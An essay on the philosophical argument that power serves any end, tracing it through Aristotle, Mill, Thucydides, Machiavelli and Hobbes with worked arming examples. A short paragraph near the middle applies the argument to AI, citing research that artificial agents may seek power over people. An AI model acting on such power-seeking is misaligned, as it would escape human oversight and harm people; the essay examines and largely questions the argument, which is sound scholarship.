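# Power as a means to any end: the argument in political philosophy from Hobbes to AI power-seeking

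## What does it mean to say that power serves any end?

A miser, a saint and a conqueror want different things, yet money, good health and loyal allies would help all of them. With money, for example, the miser can earn interest, the saint can buy bread for the poor, and the conqueror can pay his soldiers. Political philosophers have built an argument about power on cases like this. If power helps people get whatever they want, then everyone has a reason to seek it, and if nobody can be sure of keeping what they have, everyone has a reason to go on seeking it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) gave the best-known version of this argument.

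"Power" has a wide meaning here. In *Leviathan*, his main political work, Hobbes defined a person's power as the "present means to obtain some future apparent good". The good is "apparent" because it only has to look good to the person who wants it. His examples of power include bodily strength, riches, reputation, friends, eloquence, good looks and good luck. In this sense, a king with an army and a shopkeeper trusted by the whole street both have power. Hobbes rated the sciences as small powers because few people know enough to recognise them in anyone else.

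### Final ends and instrumental goods

People want a final end for its own sake and an instrumental good because it helps them reach another end. Aristotle drew this distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics* by following chains of purposes. In one chain, the bridle-maker works for the rider, the cavalryman rides to carry out the general's strategy, and the general wants victory. He argued that such a chain has to stop somewhere, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, it would go on forever and their desire would be "empty and vain". His examples of instrumental goods were wealth and flutes, and his example of a final end was happiness, which he said nobody chooses for the sake of anything else.

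Some goods are both means and ends. Aristotle thought that people choose honour and pleasure for themselves and also because they expect these to make them happy. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), described how a means can become an end. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people want it for what it will buy. But they associate it so strongly with what it buys that some, such as misers, come to want the money itself, and want it more and more while their other desires fade.

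Mill put power in nearly the same class as money. Unlike money, it gives some pleasure directly, but he thought its strongest attraction was the "immense aid" it gives to our other wishes. He did not think it an illness to come to love a means for its own sake. He thought love of virtue begins the same way, and that life would be poor if this could never happen. But he added that the love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to others.

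The argument that power serves any end is about power as an instrumental good. Someone who wants power for its own sake doesn't need to be convinced that it is useful, and may have no reason to stop seeking it when it is no longer useful.

A similar modern idea appears in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999). John Rawls wanted to judge how fairly a society divides things among people whose plans differ, so he looked for "primary goods", which "normally have a use whatever a person's rational plan of life". His list includes rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which a society can distribute, and health, vigour, intelligence and imagination, which it can influence but not hand out. The list does not name power, but wealth and opportunity are power in Hobbes's sense. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, such as a hermit under a vow of poverty, who has little use for an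 income.

### The general argument

Put in general terms, and without the details that any one philosopher added, the argument goes like this:

1. Every end needs means. Whoever wants something must be able to bring it about, or must depend on luck.
2. Some means serve nearly all ends. Money, health, knowledge and allies are the usual examples.
3. Future needs and threats are uncertain. What is enough today may be too little next year.
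4. Other agents have power too, and they can use it to cancel one's own. A town wall is worth less once the neighbours have bought cannon.
5. So more power is always worth seeking.

The first two steps would hold for a person alone on an island. They explain why she wants some power, but not why she would want more once she has enough for her purposes. Uncertainty about the future and the presence of rivals are supposed to explain that. Hobbes relied on both, since he thought even people content with moderate power must add to it to keep it.

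Still, the conclusion is stronger than the four premises support. They make it plausible that more power would be good to have if gaining it required no sacrifice and nobody reacted to it. The claim that power is "always worth seeking" also assumes that the sacrifice is never too great and that other people's reactions never leave the seeker worse off than before. Neither assumption is obviously true.

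Whether more power is always useful depends partly on whether a person's wants ever end. Suppose a woman wants to found a school and, with her savings and her friends, already has a 95 per cent chance of managing it. More power can raise that chance by at most five percentage points, so unless it takes very little effort to get, she should stop collecting it and start building. Hobbes's answer is that she will want something else once the school is open. He could accept that people want some things for their own sake, but he denied, against the older moral philosophers, that any utmost aim or greatest good would leave a person with nothing further to desire. If he is right, there is no obvious point at which a person's means are sufficient.

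### Three claims inside the argument

People who state the argument often treat three claims as one. The usefulness claim is that some power helps with almost any end. The accumulation claim is that it is always rational to seek more power than one has. The domination claim is that rationally seeking power means gaining control over other agents. Someone can accept the usefulness claim and reject the other two.

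The usefulness claim is the safest of them, partly because it is close to true by definition. If "power" just means whatever helps a person get what she wants, the claim is trivially true. It becomes informative once someone names the things that are supposed to help, such as money or public office, but then it has exceptions, since public office doesn't help a hermit. The words "some" and "almost any" in the claim allow for such exceptions, and few of the philosophers who attack the larger argument dispute this part.

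Relations between states provide a counterexample to the accumulation claim. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, written during the Cold War, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz called power "a possibly useful means" and argued that states run risks when they have too much of it as well as too little. A weak state may invite an attack that a stronger one would have deterred, while a very strong state may frighten others into arming and combining against it. Sensible leaders therefore try to have an appropriate amount of power, and in a crisis they care more about security. Waltz was correcting Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist before him, who had described the rational statesman as always striving for more power.

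Suppose three states have ten divisions each, and no two of them are allied. The first state raises five more. If the others did nothing, it would now be 50 percent stronger than either of them, so the extra divisions are useful in the sense that the usefulness claim requires. But the other two are alarmed and form an alliance, so the first state now faces twenty divisions with fifteen and is less safe than it was with ten. Waltz mentions two German leaders, Bethmann Hollweg before the First World War and Hitler before the Second, who hoped that no united opposition would form against them.

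A state strong enough to defeat every possible coalition would escape this difficulty. But to become that strong, it would first have to pass through a stage at which it is strong enough to frighten everyone but not yet strong enough to beat them all. The example therefore shows that the next increase in power can leave an agent worse off even if it cares only about its own safety. It does not prove that unlimited power is never worth having.

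Hobbes noticed that some gains endanger their owner. In the Renascence Editions text of *Leviathan*, he says that riches are power when their owner is generous, because generosity wins friends and servants, but that the riches of someone who gives nothing away attract envy and leave him "as a prey". He therefore denied that such riches are power. A defender of the accumulation claim could similarly say that the five extra divisions were never power, since they made the state less safe. This would save the claim, but "always seek more power" would then mean "always seek whatever will turn out to have helped", which doesn't help a ruler decide whether to raise another division.

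The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives a different kind of counterexample in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The robbery would conflict with those values even if nobody formed a coalition against him. Thorstad uses the case to separate three claims: that something would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower everybody else.

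Thorstad would surely accept the money as a gift, so one could reply that the bank case counts only against robbery. But if the accumulation claim means only that more power is welcome when it requires no sacrifice and conflicts with nothing, it is no stronger than the usefulness claim. It then no longer explains why anyone would make sacrifices for power, let alone start a war for it.

The domination claim fails more simply, because people can also gain power by cooperating. Hobbes wrote that "to have friends is power", since friends are strengths united, and he thought the greatest human power was the combined power of most people, joined by consent. He also listed servants beside friends, and he was thinking chiefly of a state, in which people consent to put their combined strength at the disposal of a single will. But two farmers who agree to bring in each other's harvest can each do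 more than before, without either giving the other orders or anyone losing power.

The domination claim seems more plausible when two people want something only one of them can have, but even then one can win without controlling the other. Hobbes observed that competitors for riches, honour or command get their way by killing, subduing, supplanting or repelling one another. Of these, only subduing amounts to control. A candidate who wins an office by being better qualified supplants her rival but leaves him free to do as he likes.

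Two terms help distinguish these cases. Power-to is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, and power-over is its ability to control or constrain what other agents do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) counts Hobbes's definition as a classic statement of power-to, though theorists disagree about how the two are related. The domination claim in effect assumes that anyone who wants more power-to must get it through power-over.

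### Hobbes, and the question

Hobbes was the son of a clergyman in Malmesbury, in the west of England. After Oxford he became a tutor to the Cavendish family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, he worked for them for most of his life, which gave him access to books and to the philosophers and scientists of his day. He was past fifty when he wrote *The Elements of Law*, the first of his three main political works, which he circulated in 1640. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2002) describes it as a kind of long briefing paper for royalists in parliament, which he did not intend to publish. It was not printed until 1650. *De Cive* ("On the Citizen") followed in 1642 and *Leviathan* in 1651, with a revised Latin version in 1668.

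Hobbes, who was associated with the royalists, had left for Paris by the time war broke out between King Charles I and Parliament in 1642, and he stayed there until 1651. He came to believe that almost any government is better than civil war and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, that all governments except absolute ones are prone to collapse into civil war.

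Hobbes's readers still disagree about what goes wrong among people who have no government. Some think these people are shortsighted and sacrifice their long-term interests to what they want now. Others think each person may be reasoning correctly, but in a situation where correct reasoning by everyone leaves everyone worse off. Still others blame pride, spite and envy, either in a few people or in everyone to some degree. An observer who saw only that a man was stockpiling weapons could not tell whether he was making an error, taking a sensible precaution in bad circumstances, or indulging a passion for being feared.

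Researchers now argue similarly that power would probably help an artificial agent achieve its final goals, whatever they are, so the agent may come to seek power over people. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in this argument but doubts how much anyone can predict from it without knowing the agent's goals.

The question for people, states and machines is when seeking power is rational, and when it is a mistake or a disorder. It is a mistake when the power hurts the seeker's aims more than it helps them, as the five extra divisions did. It is better called a disorder in a case like that of Mill's miser, if the wish for more keeps growing after the purposes it once served have gone.

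## Did Thucydides and Machiavelli make the argument before Hobbes?

Thucydides and Machiavelli both came close to making the argument before Hobbes. Thucydides, an Athenian general, wrote a history of the war that Athens and Sparta fought from 431 to 404 BC. Niccolò Machiavelli served the republic of Florence until it fell in 1512, then wrote about how rulers and republics gain and lose power. Both wrote mainly about states and tried to explain why a state that has power finds it hard to stop seeking more.

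Thucydides put most of this reasoning into speeches. He wrote that he kept to the general sense of what the speakers had said but also had them say what he thought each occasion called for, so it is often unclear whether an argument belongs to the speaker, to Thucydides or to both.

### The Athenian speeches

Athens led an alliance of Greek cities against Persia and over the following decades turned the alliance into an empire. In 432 BC, when Sparta's allies were pressing for war, Athenian envoys at Sparta defended the empire. In Hobbes's translation of Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, they say that the allies had asked Athens to take command, and that circumstances then forced the Athenians to enlarge their dominion, chiefly out of fear, next for honour and lastly for profit.

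By that time, the envoys explain, many cities hated Athens, which had put down revolts in some of them, and Sparta had turned from a friend into a rival. Any ally that broke away would have gone over to Sparta, weakening Athens and strengthening its rival. Giving up the empire would not have made Athens an ordinary, unthreatened city again.

The envoys thus name three ends that one empire served (safety, standing and wealth), which is a modest form of the usefulness claim. Their argument from fear supports keeping power and, in the early years, adding to it. To defend ruling over others in general, they add that the weak have always lived under the strong and that people naturally want to rule. This is the domination claim, or close to it, but it no longer rests on danger, because people can want to rule without fearing anyone.

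It matters which motive came first, because a city that expands out of fear could stop once it was safe, while one that expands for honour or profit might not. In Richard Crawley's translation, quoted in ACOUP's *Collections* (2019), the envoys say that fear was their principal motive and that honour and interest "afterwards came in". But a few sentences later they list the three again with honour first.

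Pericles, the leading Athenian politician of the time, made a narrower argument in 430 BC, when plague and invasion had made many Athenians want peace. In the 1914 edition of Crawley's translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, he tells them that their empire is a tyranny. He says it was perhaps wrong to take it, but letting it go is unsafe because the people they have ruled now hate them. This is a reason to keep the empire, but not to expand it.

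Pericles seems to have seen the difference. Before the war, he advised the Athenians not to enlarge the empire while they were fighting, and said he feared their own mistakes more than the enemy's plans. Sententiae Antiquae's *Really, We Have To Go to War* translates the passage. He therefore rejected the accumulation claim, at least for the length of the war. He also reversed the domination claim, since he thought Athens needed power because it already controlled others.

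The bluntest version comes from 416 BC, when Athens sent a force to the small neutral island of Melos and demanded its submission. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice. Korab-Karpowicz (2006), in *How International Relations Theorists Can Benefit by Reading Thucydides*, quotes them as saying that justice enters discussions only when both sides are under equal compulsion, and that otherwise the stronger side gets as much as it can and the weak must accept it. When the Melians said they trusted in the gods, the envoys replied, in Hobbes's version of Thucydides, that men "by necessity of nature" rule wherever they are strong enough, and that the Melians would do the same in their place. The Melians held out, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men of military age and sold the women and children as slaves.

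In that reply the envoys don't explain why ruling is useful. They treat domination as a law of nature. Elsewhere in the dialogue they argue that taking Melos would make the empire larger and safer. Korab-Karpowicz objects that Melos was too weak to be a real threat, but the envoys were worried that their other subjects might take a free Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness. That is a better reason, but it depends on other subjects watching, while a law of nature would hold regardless.

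A year later the Athenians debated whether to send a fleet to Sicily. Alcibiades, an ambitious general who wanted to lead it, came closest to the accumulation claim. He said that cities win empires by helping whoever asks, and that a city that chooses whom to help will gain little and endanger what it has. He added that people often attack a stronger power before it can attack them. He argued that Athens therefore cannot decide where its empire will stop and, in the translation that Ellopos reprints, "must scheme to extend" it. His reason is clearer in another translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, where he says that if the Athenians do not rule others, they are in danger of being ruled by others.

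Here insecurity alone is supposed to require growth, with no mention of a natural love of ruling. But Alcibiades made the argument about Athens in particular, telling the Athenians that a quiet policy might suit other states and could not suit theirs unless they changed their whole way of life. He also assumed that conquest would reduce the danger, but a new possession across the sea needs ships and soldiers to hold it, and it may alarm neutral cities.

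Nine years earlier, the Syracusan politician Hermocrates had begun from much the same view of human nature but concluded that fear of a stronger power was a reason to make peace with one's neighbours. He told the cities of Sicily that people rule those who give way and guard against those who attack. But the Athenians were able to operate in Sicily only because some Sicilians had invited them. In Hobbes's translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Hermocrates says that if the cities settled their quarrels with each other, they would soon be free of the common danger, without a war.

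### Did Thucydides agree with his speakers?

There is some evidence that Thucydides did. He wrote in his own voice that the truest cause of the war, though the least discussed, was the growth of Athenian power, which frightened the Spartans and "necessitated the war". Political realists, who explain what states do mainly by their need for power and security, often treat him as the founder of their school. Engelsberg Ideas' *Thucydides was a Realist* defends this reading and argues that his work teaches a prudent state to look first to its own defences and not rely too much on friends, justice or the gods.

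But in that famous sentence, Sparta is the one forced to act, because Athens had been accumulating power. If the sentence states a general law, the law is that a growing power frightens its rivals into fighting it. This is much closer to Waltz's warning about states that become too strong than to Alcibiades's advice. And when Thucydides described the civil wars inside Greek cities, he put the desire to rule, which he traced to greed and ambition, ahead of fear as their cause.

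The Sicilian expedition ended in 413 BC with the loss of the whole fleet and army. Reading it together with Melos, Korab-Karpowicz argues that power without moderation and a sense of justice produces an uncontrolled desire for more power, and that the Athenians overestimated their strength. Thucydides himself, in his second book, blamed the failure less on misjudging the enemy than on the politicians at home, who were fighting each other for the leadership and did not support the men they had sent. On that view a better-governed Athens might have won, so his account of the disaster does not clearly refute Alcibiades.

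The expedition is stronger evidence against the claim of necessity. Pericles had recommended another policy, and in the debate the general Nicias argued for staying at home. The Athenians chose to go when they could have stayed. Joho (2022), in *Pericles' Containment of Necessity and the Scope for Choice*, goes further and presents Pericles as Thucydides's model of a person who resists natural necessity through reason and resolve.

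Thucydides also included a speech in which human nature drives people to seek power and leads them into folly. In 427 BC the Athenians voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a subject city that had revolted, and met again the next day to reconsider. Diodotus, who is otherwise unknown, argued that executions would not deter future rebels. He said that poverty makes people bold out of necessity, and plenty makes them greedy through pride. Desire prompts them to act, hope encourages them, and luck tempts them into risks beyond their means. He thought cities were especially prone to this, because their freedom or their rule over others is at stake and because each man overrates his own strength when he is part of a crowd.

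Diodotus agreed with the envoys at Sparta and Melos that no law can hold human nature back. The envoys used this as an excuse, and at Sparta they added that nobody can blame people in danger for looking after their interests. But Diodotus described people driven by nature as bad judges of their interests, and the Mytileneans had just misjudged theirs. So even if an agent cannot help seeking power, seeking it may not be sensible. *Reason and necessity*, a study of the Mytilene speeches, treats them as Thucydides's way of showing the limits and failures of reasoning under the pressure of war or empire.

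Some scholars reject the realist reading. Kokaz (2001), in *Moderating power*, places Thucydides closer to Aristotle than to the sophists, the teachers who set human nature against mere convention. She thinks his main lesson is moderation and practical wisdom. Mark Fisher and Kinch Hoekstra, in *Thucydides and the Politics of Necessity*, find that his characters mean different things by necessity at different times and share no single argument from it. According to the Dublin Review of Books' *World History*, they also think that talk of necessity creates it, because an assembly that believes it has no choice will act as if it had none.

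Thucydides probably thought the pressures on Athens were real but left room for good and bad decisions. He included an argument for endless expansion, but in a speech by a man who wanted military command.

### Machiavelli on fear of loss

Machiavelli usually argued in his own voice. In chapter 3 of *The Prince*, a short book of advice for a ruler, he calls the wish to acquire natural and ordinary. He says that people who acquire when they can will earn praise, or at least no blame, but that those who try without having the strength deserve blame. The desire may be natural, then, but acting on it is often a mistake. His main example is King Louis XII of France, who took Milan and then lost his position in Italy by mishandling both the weaker and the stronger states.

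The argument from insecurity appears in Machiavelli's longer book on republics, *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius*, a commentary on the Roman historian Livy. In its fifth chapter he asks who causes more trouble in a republic, people who want to gain power or people who fear losing it. His example is Marcus Menenius, a Roman of common birth whose job as dictator was to investigate corrupt attempts to win office. The nobles suspected that he would use his powers against them and spread accusations about him. Menenius resigned, stood trial and was acquitted.

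Machiavelli concludes that those who already have power usually do more harm than those who want to gain it. Fear of loss gives them the same passions, because nobody feels sure of what he has unless he is taking something new from others. This argument already moves from insecurity to accumulation, since a man who wants only to keep what he has will behave like someone who wants more.

Machiavelli was describing how people feel, though, and he did not say that new gains make them safer. He gave a reason to think gains can make them less safe. The arrogance of the powerful makes those who have nothing want a share, or revenge, so each gain can produce new enemies. Hobbes later turned the feeling into a claim of fact, that a person cannot secure what he has without getting more.

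Machiavelli also did not think that everyone wants to rule. In the same chapter he says that the nobles have a great desire to dominate, while the common people only want not to be dominated. If he is right, the domination claim is false of most people in any city. But he did not hold this view firmly. In chapter 37 he says that the Roman commons, after winning tribunes to protect them from the nobles, immediately began to fight for a share of the nobles' honours and wealth.

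That chapter also gives a second explanation for why people accumulate power, based on desire instead of fear. When people no longer fight from necessity, they fight from ambition. Nature has made them able to want everything but not to get it, so their desires always exceed their power to satisfy them. Some then try to get more while others try to keep what they have, and this leads to war. This explains why people keep seeking power, but it is a poor reason to do so, because no amount of power will satisfy desires that always exceed it.

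Machiavelli applies the argument to whole states in chapter 6. He first considers an alternative, a republic strong enough to be hard to conquer but not so strong that it frightens its neighbours. States make war on a republic either to master it or because they fear it will master them, and this balance would remove both causes. If a state could maintain it, he says, it would have found the true form of political life.

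Machiavelli does not think a state can count on staying small. He argues that human affairs must always either rise or fall, and that necessity leads states to do many things that reason does not recommend. Sparta and Venice had constitutions suited to staying small. When they expanded anyway, Sparta lost its dominion after the revolt of Thebes, and Venice lost its mainland gains in one battle. He adds that a small state that never had to fight would become soft and divided. He therefore recommends the Roman model of a large armed population, despite the constant quarrels it brings.

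Strictly, this is an argument for being able to expand. A founder cannot know whether his republic will have to grow. If he copies Sparta and the republic is forced to expand, he loses everything. If he copies Rome, he puts up with disorder but can keep what he is forced to take. That is reasonable if forced expansion is likely and preparing for it does only moderate harm, but Machiavelli's own history gives reason to doubt both. He says in chapter 5 that liberty lasted longer in Sparta and Venice than in Rome, and he also credits Sparta in the *Discourses* with keeping its laws for more than eight hundred years. By his account, Rome's quarrel over how to divide land, including land taken from enemies, eventually led to civil war and Caesar's tyranny.

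### What Hobbes took from them

Hobbes's translation of Thucydides came out in 1629, twenty-two years before *Leviathan*. *A Note on Hobbes's Thucydides* (Demetriou, 2022) explains that the existing English version was translated from a French translation of a Latin one. Hobbes worked directly from the Greek, so he had thought hard about these speeches, down to the choice of the words "fear", "honour" and "profit".

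In *Leviathan*, Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (distrust, the fear that others may attack first) and glory. They closely match Thucydides's profit, fear and honour, and Wight discusses the two lists together in *Gain, Fear and Glory*. Di Leo Razuk (2025), in *Influencia tucídea en la antropología hobbesiana*, takes the match as a sign that Thucydides influenced Hobbes, though he notes that Hobbes never refers to Thucydides in his works of political theory. Demetriou thinks Hobbes and Thucydides resemble each other mostly because they had similar views of politics and psychology and lived in similarly violent times.

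Hobbes's introduction to his translation of Thucydides gives some evidence of what he took from the book. In the part that appears in *Excerpts from Hobbes' Thucydides*, he says that Thucydides liked democracy least of all governments, and he complains of speakers who competed for reputation and flattered the people into desperate actions. This is a lesson about assemblies and does not suggest that Alcibiades was right about empire. But in another passage Hobbes gives two examples of the hidden motives for war, envy of another state's greatness and "fear of an injury to come". The second is very close to what he later called diffidence. He seems to have found fear as a cause of war in Thucydides, or at least found it confirmed there. It is only a guess that he also took the argument for endless accumulation from the book. Hobbes did not translate Machiavelli, so the case for Machiavelli's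 influence on him rests mostly on the similarity of their arguments.

Neither Thucydides nor Machiavelli had a general definition of power. Thucydides's speakers talk about rule, ships and allies, and Machiavelli about territory, offices and wealth, but neither writer counted a friend, a good name and an army as amounts of the same thing, as Hobbes did. Both also began with those who already had a great deal to lose, such as an imperial city or a class of nobles. They didn't try to show that a person without an empire or office would have to seek power too, whatever that person wanted.

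## Why does Hobbes think people must keep seeking more power?

Hobbes argued that even a person who would be happy with a modest life has to keep seeking power. He makes the argument across five chapters of *Leviathan*, starting with a definition of happiness in chapter 6 and ending with a war of everyone against everyone in chapter 13.

### Happiness and the future

In chapter 6 Hobbes defines happiness, or "felicity", as continual success in getting whatever one wants at the time. He thinks nobody can have lasting peace of mind in this life, because life is a kind of motion and cannot go on without desire or fear. This fits the physics of the opening chapters, where he says that a moving body keeps moving until something else stops it (*Leviathan*, modernised by Jonathan Bennett, 2004). He thinks people find this hard to accept because they get tired themselves and so imagine that everything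 seeks rest.

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a person wants not just to enjoy a thing once, but "to assure for ever the way of his future desire". A farmer who wants only bread still has to think about future harvests, so she also wants seed, a dry barn and neighbours who will help her.

This alone does not show that she needs more and more power. A pension that pays the same sum every month can satisfy an endless series of modest wants. Hobbes therefore has to explain why a steady supply of means is not enough.

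Part of the reason is that Hobbes thinks people can use power to get more of it. In chapter 8 he says that riches, knowledge and honour are all kinds of power, so a merchant, a scholar and a courtier are in a sense after the same thing. In chapter 10 he distinguishes original, or natural, power, such as unusual strength, prudence or eloquence, from instrumental power, such as riches, reputation and friends. People gain instrumental power through their natural power or through luck, and use it to get more. Hobbes compares power to a falling body, which speeds up as it falls. For example, a man with a reputation for power attracts people who need protection, and their support makes him more powerful still. Anyone whose own power doesn't grow falls behind him, even if he has taken nothing from them.

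Hobbes's best-known sentence on the subject, in Chapter 11, attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He explains that a person "cannot assure the power and means to live well" that he already has unless he acquires more. People may therefore seek more power even if they don't hope for greater pleasure and could be content with moderate power. This explanation recalls Machiavelli's point about the fear of loss.

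With the words "not always", Hobbes allows that some people do want power for the pleasure of it. His example is kings, who have more power than anyone and still work to secure it, by laws at home and wars abroad. Once it is secure, he says, they want something new. Some want fame from fresh conquests, while others want ease and sensual pleasure, or admiration for their skill in some art. This example partly undermines the claim it is meant to support, because a king who makes his throne safe and then takes up music is no longer seeking power in any ordinary sense, though he still wants things. Hobbes could reply that admiration is a kind of power too. Still, the example suggests that people seek power because they are insecure, and that some would stop if they were safe.

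### From insecurity to war

In chapter 13, Hobbes explains why people's present means are so insecure. He imagines people living in what is usually called the state of nature, with no common authority able to enforce peace. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Because they are so nearly equal, they have equal hopes of getting what they want. If two of them want the same thing and cannot both have it, neither has an obvious reason to give way, and they become enemies.

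Suppose someone plants a field or builds a house in a good spot. Others may join forces to take it, and perhaps his freedom or his life too. Whoever takes it then faces the same danger from others.

Everyone therefore distrusts everyone else, which Hobbes calls "diffidence". He thinks the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", or striking first. This means mastering as many others as one can, by force or trickery, until no one else seems powerful enough to be a danger. Hobbes says this is no more than self-preservation requires. In principle, a person could safely stop at that point, but hardly anyone would reach it, because people are nearly equal and can combine against anyone.

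In Hobbes's account, most people would not start the struggle for more power. But he says that some enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest, and conquer more than their security requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they could not hold out for long against the conquerors by only defending what they had, so they too have to increase their power by invasion.

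Hobbes had already described the same two kinds of people in *The Elements of Law* (1640). Moderate people, who claim no more than equality with others, are exposed to attack by vain people, who hope for superiority even when they are the weaker side. This produces a general distrust. Even a few vain people can cause it, because a householder who cannot tell which strangers on the road are dangerous has to be careful with all of them.

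One objection is that the moderates could build walls or band together for defence. Hobbes himself says in chapter 11 that fear of oppression leads a person either to strike first or to "seek aid by society". He answers in chapter 17 that people in a group with no common power over them disagree about how to use their strength, get in each other's way, and fight each other once the common enemy has gone (quoted in Field 2014, *Hobbes and the Question of Power*). This is surely true of many alliances. But an alliance that lasted only ten years would still protect its members for that time, and Hobbes does not show that joining one is always worse than conquest.

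People also fight for glory, which is pleasure in the thought of one's own superior power. Everyone wants others to value him as highly as he values himself, and where nobody can restrain them, people will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". For Hobbes, a state of war lasts as long as people know that others are willing to fight and have no assurance that they will not, even when no one is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

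### An arming example

Fear can produce this result among people who prefer peace. In an invented example, Anne and Ben are moderates with neighbouring farms. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to stay peaceful or arm first. The table shows how good each outcome is for Anne. Ben's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Ben stays peaceful | Ben arms |
|---|---|---|
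| Anne stays peaceful | 10 | 0 |
| Anne arms | 6 | 3 |

If both stay peaceful, they can put all their work into the crops. If only Anne arms, she is safe, but she has spent money on weapons and lost a willing trading partner. If only Ben arms, she may lose everything. If both arm, they both survive, but they are poor.

Let p be the probability that Ben arms. Anne can expect 10(1 − p) if she stays peaceful and 6(1 − p) + 3p, or 6 − 3p, if she arms. Peace is the better choice when 10 − 10p is greater than 6 − 3p, which means p is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

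Anne will therefore stay peaceful even if she is quite suspicious of Ben. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he will arm, peace is worth 5 to her and arming 4.5. But at 60 per cent, peace is worth 4 and arming 4.2, so she arms, although she has nothing against Ben and would rather have peace than conquer him. Ben may reason in the same way about her. Each then gets 3 when both could have had 10, and neither can do better by disarming alone, because whoever does so gets 0.

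Suppose Anne lives among a hundred other households and could run into any of them. Ten belong to glory-seekers, who arm whatever happens, and ninety to moderates. If she expects all the moderates to stay peaceful, p is 10 per cent. Peace is then worth 9 to her and arming 5.7, so the ten glory-seekers alone are not enough to make her arm.

But suppose a rumour spreads that there are far more than ten. Anne knows the rumour is false, but she thinks 48 of the 90 moderates will believe it and arm, so she expects 58 of the 100 households to be armed. Peace is now worth 4.2 and arming 4.26, so she arms even though she doesn't believe the rumour. The next moderate then sees one more armed household than Anne did and has a slightly stronger reason to arm.

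The threshold of 4/7 depends on the numbers in the table. Suppose that a good wall or a few reliable friends raised the value of being peaceful beside an armed neighbour from 0 to 2. Anne would then do better to stay peaceful until p reached 80 per cent, and the rumour would not change her choice. So it matters whether Hobbes is right that defence and alliances are hopeless.

### The sovereign as remedy

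Hobbes thought Anne could not solve her problem by arming faster than her neighbours. In *The Elements of Law*, he says that nobody in a state of war is strong enough to preserve himself for long, so it is rational for everyone to seek peace wherever there is hope of it. But if two people agree to disarm and nobody can enforce the agreement, whoever disarms first puts himself at the mercy of the other's greed. If there is a power over them that can compel both, he has "no reasonable cause to doubt" that the other will disarm too.

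Hobbes calls the person or assembly that holds this power the sovereign. People can create one by agreeing with each other to obey it, or by promising to obey a conqueror who threatens them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the two methods equally legitimate, since people act from fear in both.

Suppose that a sovereign forbids Anne and her neighbours to arm, and that the expected punishment takes 2 points from an offender, allowing for the chance of not getting caught. Peace is now the better choice as long as 10 − 10p is greater than 4 − 3p, or p is below 6/7 (about 86 per cent). Even if Anne still expects 58 armed households, peace is worth 4.2 to her and arming only 2.26, so she puts her weapons away. The other frightened moderates can make the same calculation, and Anne knows that they can. Her estimate of p therefore falls, without anyone's character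 changing, towards the level set by the ten households that would arm whatever happened, and it falls further if the sovereign disarms some of them.

Moderates gain more than they lose by accepting a sovereign, but some people may prefer war. In chapter 11 Hobbes says that people who love ease or knowledge, or who fear death and wounds, tend to obey a common power. Poor and hardy men discontented with their condition, and men who want military command, tend to keep a war going. He compares them to losing card players who hope for a new shuffle.

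Hobbes also insisted that the sovereign's power must have no limits. The example does not support this, because a sheriff with narrow powers could punish Anne for arming. Hobbes argued separately that someone would have to judge whether the ruler had overstepped a limit. If subjects judge for themselves, they can disagree and fight. If another body judges, that body needs a judge too, unless its own authority is unlimited. John Locke, writing later in the century, thought an absolute ruler would be more dangerous than the neighbours.

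### Power as other people's support

So far, "power" could mean just weapons and physical strength. Field thinks Hobbes began with something like this view and later changed his mind. In his early works, she argues, a person's power is his natural faculties, such as strength and knowledge. Hobbes also lists riches and friends as powers there, but he treats them as signs or channels of the faculties behind them. Riches, for example, are honourable in *The Elements of Law* because they are signs of the power that acquired them. In *Leviathan*, they are power because a generous owner can use them to win friends and servants. Noble birth was at first a sign of one's ancestors' power, and later a sign that one can easily get help.

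On this reading, a person's power in *Leviathan* consists mostly of what other people will do for him, or at least of their not getting in his way. Field's example is a race for an apple. The slower runner loses if only speed counts, but outside a fair race he may have friends who obstruct his rival, or enough money to buy the apple. A sovereign whom people set up by agreement depends on others in the same way. He is not strong enough to punish a whole country himself. His soldiers, guards and judges carry out his orders because each believes the others will.

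The political theorist Barry Hindess objected that people want such different goods that Hobbes should not treat the means to them as a single thing. Field replies that allegiance comes close to being a general means, since an ally helps with whatever one wants, over a long period. There are exceptions, since some allies are useful only for certain ends, as a lawyer is little use in a street fight.

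It also makes power harder to keep. People who follow a leader because others do may all leave once they suspect the rest are leaving. Such a leader has a reason to keep adding to his reputation and following, but conquest may not be the best way to do it. Hobbes says that powerful people gain more power by being friendly, because others love them for it. So Field's reading gives some support to the accumulation claim but makes the domination claim less plausible.

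Field also draws political conclusions from this change, some of which Justin Steinberg doubts. He asks whether the change explains why the early Hobbes underestimated the threat that informal groups pose to a sovereign. In her reply to critics for the *EHS Online Colloquium*, Field answers that Hobbes at first refused to credit such groups with any power of their own. Whichever of the two is right, Hobbes did change what he wrote about riches and noble birth.

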